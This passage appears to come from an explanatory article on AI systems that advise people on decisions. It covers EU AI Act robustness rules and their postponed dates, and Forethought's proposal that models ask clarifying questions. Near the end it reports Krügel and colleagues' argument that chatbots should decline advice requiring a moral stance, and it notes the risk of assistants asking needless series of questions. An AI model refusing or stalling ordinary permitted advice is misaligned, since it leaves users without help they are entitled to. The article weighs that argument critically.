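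Article 15 sets no maximum flip rate and doesn't mention option order. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2025)*, a legal analysis, interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. A system that chooses a different applicant when the list changes arguably lacks this resilience. But the wording leaves room for disagreement, because "consistently" most naturally means that the system keeps its level of accuracy over time, which it could do even if many answers flipped. An employer buying such software should therefore ask for its flip rate as well as its declared accuracy.

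These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

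Most systems in use before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A general assistant that helps someone choose a flat would not normally count as high-risk, so that person can't rely on Article 15 for protection.

### Should a model question the decision first?

An adviser can also reduce the risk of arbitrary advice by finding out more before making a recommendation. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, makes this case. It compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice its author hoped to see. The models often went straight into a detailed analysis, even when they could have recognised that they had too little information for it to be useful.

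In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team reports worrying behaviour. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and not pausing. Forethought suggests questioning whether the rumour is true, proposing other options, such as a 90-day pause with clear conditions for resuming, and asking whether the head of the company should decide alone. A test that offered only "pause" and "continue" could show that the recommendation is completely consistent and still miss these better options.

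The draft guidance in the note tells models to ask clarifying questions when they need more context, point out overlooked alternatives and warn users when a decision is unusually important. It also tells them to give a recommendation when they have enough information. The danger is that an assistant will ask a long series of questions even when the user's question is simple. Forethought proposes asking whether the user would thank the model for broadening the question, immediately or in hindsight. The note describes its conclusions as very tentative, and it doesn't test whether people make better decisions with this kind of advice.

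A model has better reason to ask about missing facts than to question the user's motives or priorities. Both people with the headache would have benefited from being asked how it started, and they could have answered without knowing that it mattered. In comments to the newspaper, Bean similarly questioned whether users should be responsible for knowing which symptoms to highlight. In the hiring case, a model could have learned the decisive fact by asking how soon the new employee had to work alone, without relying on the manager to notice a flip.

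Krügel and colleagues argue that chatbots should decline to give advice that requires a moral stance, and should ideally present arguments on both sides. They admit that a model may fail to recognise a moral dilemma in an everyday question. Forethought's approach would allow a recommendation as long as the model stated its view openly and left the decision to the user. That seems more useful for most personal decisions. If the options are still close after the model has asked its questions, though, it should tell the user so rather than present a slight preference as a firm recommendation.
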